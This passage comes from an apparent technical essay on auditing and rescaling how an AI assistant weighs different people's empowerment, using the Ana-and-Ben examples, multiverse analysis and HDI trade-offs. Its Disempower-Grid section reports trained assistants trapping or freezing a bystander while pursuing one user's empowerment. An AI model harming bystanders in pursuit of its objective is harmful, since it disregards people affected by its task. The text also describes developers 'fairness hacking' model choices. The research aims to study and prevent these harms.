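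Going from three steps to ten raises Ana's implicit weight relative to Ben's twentyfold, even though ξ and both people's lives stay the same. If the assistant helps nobody, P is 2.60 at three steps and 7.51 at ten. At three steps, Ana's extra speed raises P by 0.27 and Ben's extra symbol raises it by 1.10, so her improvement counts for about a quarter as much as his. At ten steps, the increases are 1.35 and 0.28, so hers counts for almost five times as much.

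The next table covers the fifth step of the audit. The starting model has a three-step horizon, lets Ana stand still, makes Ben write at every step and ignores ink. Each later row changes one of these choices. The middle column gives the gain in the sum when the assistant helps Ana and when it helps Ben, and the last column gives P in the same two cases.

| Change to the model | Gain in the sum | P, with ξ = 1 |
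|---|---|---|
| None | 1.766 or 1.755: Ana | 2.87 or 3.70: Ben |
| Horizon of six steps | 1.88 or 3.51: Ben | 5.73 or 6.25: Ben |
| Horizon of ten steps | 1.93 or 5.85: Ben | 8.85 or 7.78: Ana |
| Ana has to keep moving | 1.615 or 1.755: Ben | 2.78 or 3.33: Ben |
| Ben may pause | 1.766 or 1.415: Ana | 3.67 or 3.94: Ben |
| Ben's eight inks count | 1.766 or 1.755: Ana | 5.19 or 4.49: Ana |

An auditor should record the margins as well as the decisions. In the starting model, the sum favors Ana by so little that the result is practically a tie, and we shouldn't read much into the fact that it changes. P favors Ben by a wider margin, but counting his inks is enough to reverse that result.

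The range of horizons tested also affects how stable a decision looks. The sum switches to Ben between three and four steps, while P switches to Ana between seven and eight. A developer who wanted P's decision to look stable could say that only horizons from three to seven steps are defensible, and P would then favour Ben every time. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) warn that modellers can be led to "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs when an honest range gives inconveniently varied results. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges. For Ana and Ben, the auditor could base the range on something outside the model, such as how long the new speed or symbol will last, and fix it before computing any scores.

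### Changing several choices at once

Changing one choice at a time leaves most of the possible models untested. Saltelli and colleagues explain this with a cube in which each dimension is one uncertain input. Someone who starts at the centre and moves along one dimension at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. Every point they test lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. In three dimensions that sphere fills about half the cube, but with ten inputs it fills 0.25%.

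Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers on valuing flexibility in investment projects and found that most relied on changing one input at a time, which misses any joint effect. The choice between Ana and Ben has a joint effect. In the table, P is still higher for helping Ben if he may pause, and also if the horizon is six steps. With both changes, P is 6.50 for helping Ana and 6.30 for helping Ben, so the assistant helps Ana. An auditor could find this by testing choices in pairs, but ten choices make 45 pairs, and some effects appear only when three choices change at once.

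Simson and colleagues propose multiverse analysis, adapted from psychology, as an alternative. They list the options for every decision, run every combination and see which decisions change the result. In their case study, which predicts who in the United States has public health insurance, nine design decisions gave 61,440 combinations. They also varied only how they evaluated a finished model, for example which groups and places they included, and found that the same model could get very different fairness scores.

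Combining three horizons with three yes-or-no choices gives 24 models of Ana and Ben. The choices are whether Ana may stand still, whether Ben may pause, and whether Ben's inks count. The sum favours Ben in 18 models and Ana in six, while P favours Ana in 20 and Ben in four.

An auditor can find out which choices are responsible by sorting the models by decision and comparing the two groups. Kozlova and Yeomans describe this method, Monte Carlo filtering, as especially useful when the output is a yes or no. A large study requires random samples and a statistical test, but an auditor can compare 24 models by eye. All six models in which the sum favours Ana have a three-step horizon. All four in which P favours Ben leave out ink, and none of them has a ten-step horizon.

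The grid of 24 models is useful because it shows which choices need a justification. Ana and Ben may have no view on P, but they can sensibly discuss whether the colour of Ben's ink matters. It would be wrong to count the models as votes, because adding versions with 16 and 32 inks would increase the share in which P favours Ana without anyone learning anything about her or Ben.

A grid also makes it easy to cheat. Simson and colleagues warn of "fairness hacking", in which a developer searches the combinations for one that makes a discriminating model look fair and publishes only that one. A developer who already wanted to help Ana could do the same by choosing P and counting the inks.

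### What the Disempower-Grid experiments found

Few published systems combine the empowerment of several people, so there is little to audit. The best candidate is Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds built to test whether helping one person harms another. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner presented it in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), which they revised in 2026 under the title *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

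Each world contains two simulated people, a user and a bystander, and an assistant that tries to help the user. The people move one square at a time and can't pass through each other or move the boxes in their way. Each gets a reward for reaching a goal square, but in some worlds they must pick up a key first. The rewards are independent and both people can stand on the same goal, so they don't need to compete. The assistant doesn't know where the goals are.

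Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of assistant. One can push and pull boxes next to it, another can only push them, and a third has no body and can move any box. The fourth can also freeze the bystander for four time steps. They trained each kind to maximise an estimate of the user's empowerment and, separately, each of three substitutes for it: the variance of the user's final positions, discrete choice and entropic choice.

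In the four example worlds described in detail, the assistant disempowered the bystander under all four objectives. In one, it freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway and left the box there, trapping the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The assistant that could freeze the bystander learned to do so increasingly often during training, though its objective did not include the bystander. Disempowerment rates ranged from 27% to 96% across the conditions in the revised paper.

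Yang and colleagues also made 110 versions of the push-and-pull world by moving the keys and goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. This happened in 106 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box.

They then gave the assistant a joint objective, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 versions in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. (An appendix to the 2025 version of the paper reverses the split, reporting a rise in 51 versions and continued disempowerment in 55, so the exact split is uncertain.) The changes were small. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended about 2% higher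 than with an assistant that acted at random. In the remaining versions it ended 0.6% lower, which was not statistically significant.

The assistant with the joint objective significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's, compared with the assistant that served only the user. Yang and colleagues had expected that simply adding the bystander's empowerment wouldn't fully solve the problem. It helped the bystander more than they expected, but they question whether an assistant that gives up so much of the user's reward still does its job.

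### What equal weights meant in Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues credit the joint objective to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), but that paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, defines joint empowerment differently. It treats everybody's actions together as the input to one channel, whose output is the next state of the world. If Ana and Ben each have a switch for the hall lamp, their joint empowerment is 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit if Ana takes over both switches. This measure contains no individual scores, so it has no weights to set. Yang and colleagues introduced equal weights when they added two separate scores.

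Their system does well on the first step of the audit. The user and the bystander have the same moves, the same three-step horizon and the same kind of outcome (the square the person ends up on). The published algorithm runs the same calculation for each, so it should also pass the exchange test, because two people in the same place with the same surroundings would get the same score, apart from sampling error. No personal offset or scale factor favours either of them, so any distortion has to come from choices that apply to both.

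One such choice is to count only a person's own position. Picking up a key adds nothing to the score by itself, though in some worlds the person can't earn a reward without it. Another is the short horizon of three steps. If the assistant blocks an exit four squares away from the bystander, the bystander's score doesn't change, because they couldn't have reached it in three steps. The loss does count if the bystander later comes closer to the exit, because the assistant is trained on the total over the whole 50-step episode.

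Yang and colleagues define empowerment over the whole sequence of a person's actions, but their published algorithm varies only the first action. It then moves everyone, including the person it is scoring, at random for the remaining two steps and calculates how much information the first action provides about where that person ends up.

Scoring only the first move makes a large difference for Ana, who is alone on an open floor. If she chooses all three moves at random, the whole sequence and her final square share 4.25 bits. Her first move alone shares only 0.71 bits with that square, because the two random moves after it obscure its effect. A longer horizon now lowers her score, from 2.32 bits at one step to 1.22 at two and 0.71 at three. If the outcome is Ben's record, his first symbol stays there whatever he does next, so he scores 1 bit at every horizon. At three steps, Ben therefore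 scores higher than Ana on the estimator, but Ana scores higher on the whole-sequence measure, with 4.25 bits to his 3.

The implicit weights of real improvements also change. Suppose a person is at the closed end of a narrow corridor, with the same five actions as Ana. In one case, a box fills the next square, so the person can't move. In another, the box is on the third square along. The table gives the bits the person gains over three steps if an assistant removes the box.

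| Measure | Box on the next square | Box on the third square | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, whole sequence | 2 | 0.415 | 4.8 |
| Random actions, whole sequence | 1.31 | 0.039 | 34 |
| Random actions, first action only | 0.108 | 0.0055 | 19 |

Both measures that assume random actions give much more priority to the nearer box than capacity does, because someone who moves at random rarely reaches the third square. In Disempower-Grid, the user typically starts out boxed in, while the bystander's obstacle is often further away, at the entrance to a hallway. The equal-weight objective may therefore have favoured freeing the user over keeping the bystander's path clear more than a sum of capacities would have.

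These figures come from applying the published algorithm to an empty floor and a corridor, and they don't show that any assistant in the experiments would have acted differently under another measure. The experiments do show that adding the bystander's score largely stopped the harm in these worlds but left the user worse off. The changes in reward are the strongest evidence for this, because they don't depend on how anyone estimates empowerment. It is still unknown how much of the user's loss came from protecting the bystander and how much came from using a three-step score that tracks the user's route to the goal poorly.

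Repeating the experiment with other settings could separate the two. The settings could include different horizons, an estimator that uses whole sequences, and weights other than one to one. Yang and colleagues report that training one assistant in one world takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. At that rate, training all 110 versions would take about five and a half hours per setting, and 24 settings would take less than six days.

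Finding a model's hidden weights wouldn't settle which weights to use. Yang and colleagues write that whether the trade-off is desirable depends on normative assumptions about whose interests the assistant should serve, and they leave this for future work. They also doubt that the joint objective would extend easily to many bystanders, since it requires information about what actions each of them can take. Everyone's moves are known in a grid world, but an assistant in a hospital corridor may have a good deal of information about the nurse it works for and almost none about a visitor. If its model lists only one action for the visitor, the visitor scores 0 bits whatever happens, so giving that score equal weight in the sum doesn't protect the visitor.

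## Rescaling scores to make them comparable

An audit may show that Ben gets more bits than Ana for the same improvement. The designer could rebuild the model, but correcting the finished scores is quicker. Most of the available corrections come from debates about utility. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, argues that evidence alone can't settle how one person's utility compares with another's. He thinks people can still settle it non-arbitrarily, by giving certain states a special significance or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable. Corrections for bits similarly treat some quantity as equal for everyone.

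The choice between doubling Ana's speed and giving Ben a third symbol is a good test of rescaling. Over ten steps, Ana would go from 7.79 bits to 9.72 and Ben from 10 to 15.85, so an uncorrected sum favours giving Ben the symbol.

### Dividing by the personal ceiling

An obvious correction is to divide each person's score by their ceiling over n steps with |A| actions:

corrected score = I ÷ (n·log₂ |A|).

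This stops a longer horizon from inflating Ben's score. He reaches his ceiling at every horizon, so he always scores 1.

For the same reason, he scores 1 both before and after he receives a third symbol. His bits rise from 10 to 15.85, but so does his ceiling. Ana's corrected score falls when she speeds up. At normal speed, her ceiling is 10 × log₂ 5 = 23.2 bits and her corrected score is 0.335. At double speed, she can reach any of 13 squares in one step, so her ceiling rises to 10 × log₂ 13 = 37.0 bits. Although she can now reach almost four times as many squares in ten steps, her corrected score drops to 0.263, so an assistant that used this correction would refuse to speed her up.

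It might also take actions away from her. If Ana could only stand still or move east, she could reach 11 squares in ten steps instead of 221. Her ceiling would fall to 10 bits and her corrected score would rise to 0.346.

The correction also makes the score depend on duplicate actions again. If the modeller lists Ana's double-speed moves as 25 ordered pairs of single moves, many of which lead to the same square, her score drops from 0.263 to 0.209. The ratio measures how much of the variety in a person's actions shows up in the outcome, not how much the person can do.

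### Setting the worst case to 0 and the best to 1

Economists call the next correction the zero-one rule. It rescales each person's scores by their own worst and best cases:

corrected score = (I − worst) ÷ (best − worst).

An offset cancels because it appears in every score, and a scale factor cancels because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The rule removes both kinds of error exactly if the errors are linear.

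Rescaling also removes real differences in the size of people's gains. If extra speed takes Ana from her worst case to her best, and an extra symbol does the same for Ben, both improvements are worth 1 and raise the total equally. This is true even if Ana gains a hundredth of a bit and Ben gains a thousand bits.

The result depends on which cases the modeller includes. Suppose the model also covers a future in which Ben has four symbols, although the assistant can't provide a fourth one today. His best case is now 20 bits, so the third symbol raises his rescaled score only from 0 to 0.585, and the assistant would help Ana instead.

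For utility, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman, 1995) gives a serious argument that the rule is correct. It starts from the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which their preferences are satisfied. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. At the top, both are completely satisfied. If their preferences fit on a scale with a top and a bottom, we can compare only how far up that scale each of them is.

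Hausman supports this with a thought experiment. Ana is at the top of her ranking, and her preferences change until they are identical to Ben's, while her welfare stays the same. She is now exactly as satisfied as Ben would be at the top of his ranking. Since her welfare didn't change, she must have been equally well off before. This argument doesn't rely on fairness, which earlier writers had used to defend the rule.

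Hausman thinks the rule's results are ethically implausible. For example, people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because their best case is further away. Instead of recommending the rule, he takes these results as a reason to reject the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in a critical note also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if a theory of welfare had to yield ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would face the same problem.

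The argument is weaker still for empowerment. Zero bits means the same for everyone, but there is no upper limit equivalent to complete satisfaction. Ben's best case of 15.85 bits is only the maximum under one model. Hausman's scale also covers everything a person has conceived of. He distinguishes it from a scale that covers only the feasible options in a particular decision, which is the kind an assistant would normally have to use.

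Amartya Sen objected to the rule because of how it treats people with disabilities. If a person's best achievable state is worse than other people's, scoring both states as 1 hides the disadvantage. For example, the headband user has 21 bits per minute at their ceiling and the mouse user has 362, but the rule gives both a score of 1. An assistant that used these scores to help whoever has least would have no reason to give the headband user a better device.

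However, the rule can also help disabled people. When a software fault wastes a tenth of each user's bits, maximising the sum of their bits means repairing the mouse user's software first. If each person's range runs from their score with the fault to their score after the repair, the two repairs count equally.

Health economists have considered a similar correction to quality-adjusted life years, which are often used to compare treatments and multiply years of life by a score for quality of life. Critics object that this measure undervalues people with disabilities. *Calibrating QALYs to Respect Equality of Persons* proposes that full quality of life should mean the best health a particular person can achieve within the budget, so that one person's greatest achievable satisfaction can't have more intrinsic value than another's. The paper acknowledges that this scale shifts dramatically when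 technology or budgets change. The headband user's scale would shift in the same way. If a new device made 100 bits per minute possible, the repair would cover only 2.1 of the 81.1 bits per minute in the new range, its value would fall from 1 to 0.026, and the assistant would be less willing to fix the person's current equipment.

The rule works badly with Heitzig and Potham's P because the corrected scores are no longer in bits. With ξ = 1, a small gain counts only twice as much for a person at their worst case as for a person at their best case, so P would no longer specially protect anyone's last bit.

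### Giving everyone's scores the same variance

The zero-one rule sets each person's scale using only their lowest and highest scores. Suppose an assistant has a hundred possible acts. Half of them leave Ben with 10 bits and half leave him with 11. For Ana, 49 acts lead to 9.5 bits, 49 lead to 10.5, one leads to 0 and one leads to 20. Under the zero-one rule, one extra bit raises Ben's rescaled score by 1 and Ana's by only 0.05, so Ben's score determines almost every choice between ordinary acts.

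William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord propose a different correction in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They give everyone's scores the same variance:

corrected score = (I − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Ben's standard deviation is 0.5 bits and Ana's is 1.5, so one bit now counts three times as much for Ben as for Ana, instead of twenty times. Like the zero-one rule, this correction removes offsets and scale factors.

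Most of their paper is about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they think the same reasoning applies to comparisons between people. They want a correction that gives everyone equal say, and they offer a geometric argument. If there are n options, a person's n scores are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, and the points for all such people lie on one line. A person's distance from that line therefore measures their say. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance.

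The correction depends on how distance is defined. If distance is the largest difference on any one coordinate, the argument supports the zero-one rule. MacAskill and colleagues prefer equal variance partly because a second argument also leads to it. They take a voter's chance of deciding an election, called voting power, and weight it by how much the result matters to that voter. Equal variance is the only correction that equalises this quantity.

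Like the zero-one rule, equal variance depends on the list of situations. In the ten-step case, suppose the list contains three equally likely situations: the assistant does nothing, helps Ana or helps Ben. Each person gains in one situation out of three, so both gains are worth 2.12 standard deviations, and the sum of the rescaled scores is the same whichever person the assistant helps. Now add a fourth situation in which someone has locked Ana up and she has 0 bits. Her standard deviation rises to 3.73 bits and her gain falls to 0.52 standard deviations, while Ben's rises to 2.31, so the assistant helps Ben. Ana's ordinary improvements count for less because the modeller considered a disaster that could happen to her, so people with precarious lives would tend to lose priority.

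A modeller can also change the decision by listing the same situation twice. If "help Ben" appears once for Monday and once for Tuesday, two of the four situations include his gain. Ben's gain then falls to 2 standard deviations, while Ana's rises to 2.31, so the assistant helps her. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes a test, called cloning indifference, for this problem. The zero-one rule passes it, because a copy of a situation doesn't change anyone's worst or best case.

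A designer has to decide whether to calculate the variance separately for each decision or once for all of them. MacAskill and colleagues favour calculating it once. One reason is that rescaling for each decision can lead to circular choices. When there are only two options, it gives everyone who cares the same influence, so the majority wins, and three people can easily disagree so that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The other reason is that some decisions matter more to one person than to another. If the assistant rescaled scores for each decision, moving Ana's chair a few centimetres could count as much as letting Ben out of a locked room.

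Using one variance for all decisions requires listing every situation that might arise and its probability. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's probabilities from before they had any evidence, so that the scale doesn't change as they learn. They admit this is hard to apply and say they aim to define the right answer rather than give people a usable procedure, but an assistant needs a usable procedure. One of the collaborators on this research writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in a certain sense, because they found no clearly best correction.

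### Measuring change from a personal baseline

A simpler approach is to record how much each person's score has changed from where they started:

corrected score = I − baseline.

The three spurious bits for Ben's inks appear in both terms, so they cancel. Scale factors remain, so a factor of 2 still doubles Ben's gains.

Subtracting a baseline never changes which option a sum favours, because offsets don't affect that ranking. It does change which option P favours. In the choice between opening a door for Ana and letting Ben finish early, P with ξ = 1 favoured Ben when the scores were accurate, but his ink offset switched the decision to Ana. If we use gains instead, the totals are 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 for helping Ana and 1 + 8/14 ≈ 1.571 for helping Ben. P favours the smaller total, so the assistant helps Ana whether or not it counts the inks. This differs from the decision that accurate scores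 would produce, because subtracting the baselines removes the information that Ben started with less.

With Ben's scale factor of 2, the second total falls to 1.327 and the assistant helps Ben, so this error can still determine the outcome.

A baseline also treats the starting distribution as fair. If Ana falls from 21 bits to 20 and Ben falls from 1 bit to 0, both have lost one bit, and P protects them equally. P would therefore fail a designer who chose it to protect people with little power.

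Baselines are more useful for telling whether each person is above or below a meaningful zero, which List treats as a third kind of comparison, distinct from comparisons of levels and of gains. With a baseline as the zero, we can tell that Ana has gained and Ben has lost even if their scores have different offsets and scale factors. An assistant could therefore refuse any act that lowers someone's score below their baseline. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar constraint on the long-term power of a whole group, and warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. A separate constraint for each person would be even harder to satisfy, and it wouldn't help the assistant choose between two favours that harm nobody.

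### Using one model for everyone

All the corrections so far start with a separate model for each person and adjust the scores afterwards. The alternative is to describe everyone with the same variables, resolution, horizon and noise from the start. For example, if the model includes Ben's inks, it must also include Ana's. The modeller then can't add bits to one person's score by describing that person in more detail, and two people in the same physical situation get the same score.

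Heitzig and Potham use a single world model in this way, although their measure counts attainable goals. They hope to derive the lists of possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general, so designers wouldn't need data on any particular person's goals. That would make errors specific to individuals less likely, but the result would also depend on whose lives the general data describe.

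Suppose a shared model tracks text typed on a keyboard and whether each person's hands are moving. Ana types ten characters, choosing each from 26 letters and a space, and has 47.5 bits of empowerment. Ben is deaf and signs ten words, choosing each from a vocabulary of a thousand. He has 99.7 bits, but the model gives him only 10 because it records just whether he moves his hands at each step. If he learned another thousand signs, he would gain 10 bits, but the model's figure would not change.

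Swapping the two people wouldn't reveal this problem, because Ana would also score 10 bits if she had to sign. The model treats individuals alike but describes typing much better than signing. The designer could add variables for signs, music, gardening and other activities. But every new variable also brings in trivial differences, like the settings on the toggle board, so someone has to decide which differences to leave out.

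### Choosing the weights openly

A designer could instead give each person a weight w and publish it:

total = Σ w·I.

In the ten-step case, Ben gains 3.03 times as many bits as Ana. A weight of 3.03 on her bits and 1 on his would make the two weighted gains equal, and a higher weight on hers would make the assistant help her. If an exchange test shows that Ben has a scale factor of 2, a weight of one half on his bits cancels it.

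Under P, a weight can cancel an offset if it multiplies Ben's whole term, 2^(−ξI), instead of his bits. With ξ = 1, a weight of 8 cancels his three spurious bits. This violates Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom as written, because Ben's recorded score now counts differently from Ana's. But it treats both people equally, which the axiom was meant to ensure.

These examples are easy because the rescaling corrects a known error. If Ana wants a higher weight because walking matters more to her than writing does to Ben, the formula can't be used to check whether she is right. Publishing the weights at least shows that someone made a judgement, and lets Ben object to it.

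A weight means little without the model it belongs to, because the weight that makes the two improvements equal is 3.03 at ten steps and 0.99 at three. Publishing the trade-offs themselves would be clearer, for example that doubling Ana's speed counts as much as giving Ben a third symbol. People could discuss these trade-offs without understanding bits, and the designer would have to adjust the weights to preserve them whenever the model changed.

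### Goalposts in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, shows that much can stay hidden even when the formula is public. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head into one score for each country. It compares dimensions of life instead of people, but it uses the same kind of rescaling as the zero-one rule. Each dimension has a lower goalpost that counts as 0 and an upper goalpost that counts as 1.

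Until 2010, the index was the ordinary average of the three rescaled scores. The 2010 edition replaced this with the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores' product. This made it harder for a country to offset a very low score in one dimension with a high score in another.

Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, examined what this did to the trade-offs between dimensions. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, argues that nobody can properly assess such an index without knowing them. We can work one out from the 2010 goalposts, which were 20 and 83.2 years for life expectancy and $163 and $108,211 for yearly income, with income on a logarithmic scale. Under the geometric mean, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as this many extra dollars of income per head:

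income × ln(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20).

The table applies this to two imaginary countries. For comparison, it also gives the value of a year under an ordinary average with the same goalposts.

| Country | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| $200 a year, life expectancy of 50 | $20.56 | $1.36 |
| $40,000 a year, life expectancy of 80 | $4,113 | $3,669 |

The new formula cuts the value of a year of life by about a tenth in the rich country and by more than nine tenths in the poor one. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, reports the same pattern and says most users won't realise that the index now gives much less weight to longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. He also found that the index values extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

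In an ordinary average, the distance between the goalposts sets the trade-off because it acts as a scale factor. In the geometric mean, the upper goalposts cancel out, but the lower ones still affect the trade-off because they act as offsets. For example, if the lower goalpost for income were $100 instead of $163, a year of life in the poor country would be worth $4.62 instead of $1.36. Similarly, when Ana's and Ben's bits are combined, a sum is sensitive to scale factors and a product is sensitive to offsets.

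The index's defenders didn't accept that these prices were a problem. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the office that produces the index, replied to critics who said the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. He thought the method should be judged by whether it made sense, not by which regions it favored. The new formula also changed Africa's position only slightly, from 64.1% of the world average to 62.3%.

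Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that Rodríguez was inconsistent. According to Ravallion, Rodríguez called it "incorrect" even to calculate the value of a year of life in money, but also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs. It is hard to see how trade-offs could be a reason to change the formula but irrelevant to judging the new one.

Rodríguez's position is easier to defend for an index that only ranks countries. In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) finds that Ravallion's preferred alternative to the HDI has more sensible trade-offs but produces less sensible rankings. But an assistant chooses between acts that help one person or another rather than ranking people, so the trade-offs determine what it does.

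### Matching the correction to the rule

Dividing by the personal ceiling suits none of the four aggregation rules. The table shows which other corrections suit each rule and which to avoid.

| Rule | Errors that matter | Suitable corrections | Corrections to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Scale factors | A shared model, or a weight on each person's bits. The zero-one rule or equal variance, if people agree on the list of situations. | A baseline, which changes nothing |
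| Product | Offsets | A shared model | A baseline or the zero-one rule, since one person at 0 makes the product 0. Equal variance, which gives negative scores. |
| Minimum | Both | A shared model. A baseline, if the aim is to limit the largest loss and scale factors are similar. | The zero-one rule, if some people's best cases are much worse than others' |
| P | Both | A shared model, or a weight on each person's term to cancel a known offset | The zero-one rule or equal variance, which change the unit that ξ depends on. A baseline, if the aim is to protect people who start with little. |

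## Measuring attainable goals instead of influence

Instead of rescaling bits of influence, a designer could measure something closer to what Ana and Ben might want. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, and they replace it with goal-attainment power, which is also in bits. On the toggle board, the person has four possible goals, each of which is to enter a different room. Goal-attainment power is 2 bits if the doors work and at its minimum if only the toggles work, so an assistant that raised it would open the doors.

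### From a goal to a score

A goal here is a set of world states in which the person has what they want. For example, many different states satisfy the goal "Ana is in the garden". The assistant needs a goal set, which lists the goals Ana might have, and a model of what she would do if she had each one. It doesn't try to learn which goal she actually has.

For every goal in the set, the assistant calculates a goal-attainment capability, C:

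- If the current state satisfies the goal, C is 1.
- If the period has ended without the goal, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times the average value of C over the possible next states.

The average is over what could happen if Ana pursues this goal and everyone else behaves as the model predicts. C is therefore a discounted probability. If Ana has a 0.8 probability of reaching the garden in exactly two steps, and γ is 0.99, then C = 0.99² × 0.8 ≈ 0.78.

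Her power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goal set and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that sets how much reliability matters. If Ana can attain any of eight goals with certainty and without discounting, she has 3 bits whatever ζ is. With ζ = 2, a goal that she could attain half the time counts for a quarter of a certain one.

### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from axioms. For C, they require among other things that it be zero exactly when the person can't reach the goal, and that until then it depend only on the probabilities of the values that C could take at the next step. These axioms also allow formulas that transform the values nonlinearly before averaging them. They choose the discounted probability because it is the simplest formula, and they consider this more honest than adding axioms to force that result.

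The axioms for I leave less choice. Neutrality makes every goal count equally, and another axiom requires that adding a goal the person can't attain leave I unchanged. Two more repeat conditions on P, with goals in place of people. Together, the axioms give I the same structure as P. The same function f is applied to every C, and I is an increasing function of the sum of the results.

The next axiom is that power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so f must curve upwards. Discounting all of a person's capabilities by the same factor must also leave the ranking unchanged, which leaves only f = C^ζ, up to a constant factor, with ζ above 1. Finally, power must add up across independent parts of life, which requires a logarithm. If Ana has eight attainable goals at home and four at work, she has 32 combinations of the two, and her 3 bits and 2 bits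 should add up to 5.

The axiom about unattainable goals is attractive because Ana loses nothing by having ambitions she can't fulfil, whereas the zero-one rule counts people as worse off if they can imagine more bliss. Neutrality is harder to accept because it counts all attainable goals equally, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms did with options. If the goal set contains eight towns for Ana and eight door colours for Ben, they again have 3 bits each. The measure gives a more sensible answer only if whoever writes the goal set leaves out most of the colours.

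### The argument for ζ = 2

The table compares capacity with goal-attainment power for four lamps. The two goals are for the lamp to be on and for it to be off after one press of the switch, and the owner always makes the better choice. The axioms exclude ζ = 1, but it is a useful limiting case.

| Lamp | Capacity | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
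| Does the opposite one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Stuck on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flickers at random | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Heitzig and Potham prove that power with ζ = 1 is never below capacity in cases like these, where each outcome of a single choice is a goal and the person chooses perfectly. Their main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Someone with full control over k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance picks among the k outcomes whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ)·log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. They suggest reading the first case as a powerful person facing a powerless nature and the second as the reverse, so the two values should be equally far from zero.

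This argument fits badly with another of their axioms, coverage, which requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. A person has therefore always attained at least one goal, so their power can't be negative. The symmetry exists only in examples that break the axiom. Heitzig and Potham also support ζ = 2 on grounds of mathematical convenience, pointing out that it gives a simple relationship with capacity and with collision entropy, a measure based on the chance that two random draws match.

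The choice of ζ can change who has more bits. Suppose Ana could attain any of eight goals with probability one half, and Ben could attain either of two with certainty. Ben has 1 bit for any ζ. Ana has 1.5 bits if ζ is 1.5, 1 bit if ζ is 2, and 0 bits if ζ is 3.

A ζ above 1 suits choices that people make only once, whatever its exact value. Three unreliable lamps together have more capacity than one perfect lamp. But if the goals are to send a "yes" and to send a "no", the three lamps give only 0.92 bits of power with ζ = 2, which is less than the perfect lamp gives.

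### Allowing for human error

Capacity is calculated as if a person could use a channel as well as anyone could. C depends on what the person would actually do, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling people as acting partly from habit and partly by a rule that makes better actions more likely without guaranteeing them. A number β sets how reliably a person picks the best action, and it can differ from person to person.

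Their clearest example is a menu. Suppose each of k options leads to a different goal. The chance of picking the right one is e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1), so

I = log₂ k + ζ·log₂[e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1)].

Adding options raises the first term and lowers the second. Power is highest when the number of options, k, is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1). If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the best menu has 19 options and gives 2.40 bits. A menu of 8 options gives 2.14 bits, and one of 100 gives 1.51. An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options beyond 19.

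People's mistakes also give the assistant a reason to check its instructions. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and γ is 0.99, obeying at once gives a C of 0.89 for each of two possible orders. Asking for confirmation once raises C to 0.96, but asking again would lower it because the added delay would outweigh the reduction in errors.

This is sensible for one user, but β can distort a comparison between two. Suppose Ana and Ben face the same eight options, and the assistant assigns her a β of 3 and him a β of 1. She has 2.14 bits and he has −0.68, so under the population rule P with ξ = 1, his bits count seven times as much as hers. That might be right if Ben finds choosing difficult, but perhaps he has unusual tastes that the assistant has mistaken for errors. His recorded power would then be highest with two options, at 0.10 bits, so the assistant would count cutting his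 menu from eight to two as an improvement, even though he could have used the other six.

The exchange test can't show whether β is wrong, because β describes the person and stays the same when they change desks. To check Ben's β, somebody would have to find out how often he regrets his choices.

### What the range from 0 to 1 achieves

Heitzig and Potham note that C could be seen as a kind of utility, but say that its natural range from 0 to 1 avoids typical problems of aggregating utilities, such as the lack of a unique scale and the risk that "utility monsters", whose utility has no upper limit, dominate the sum.

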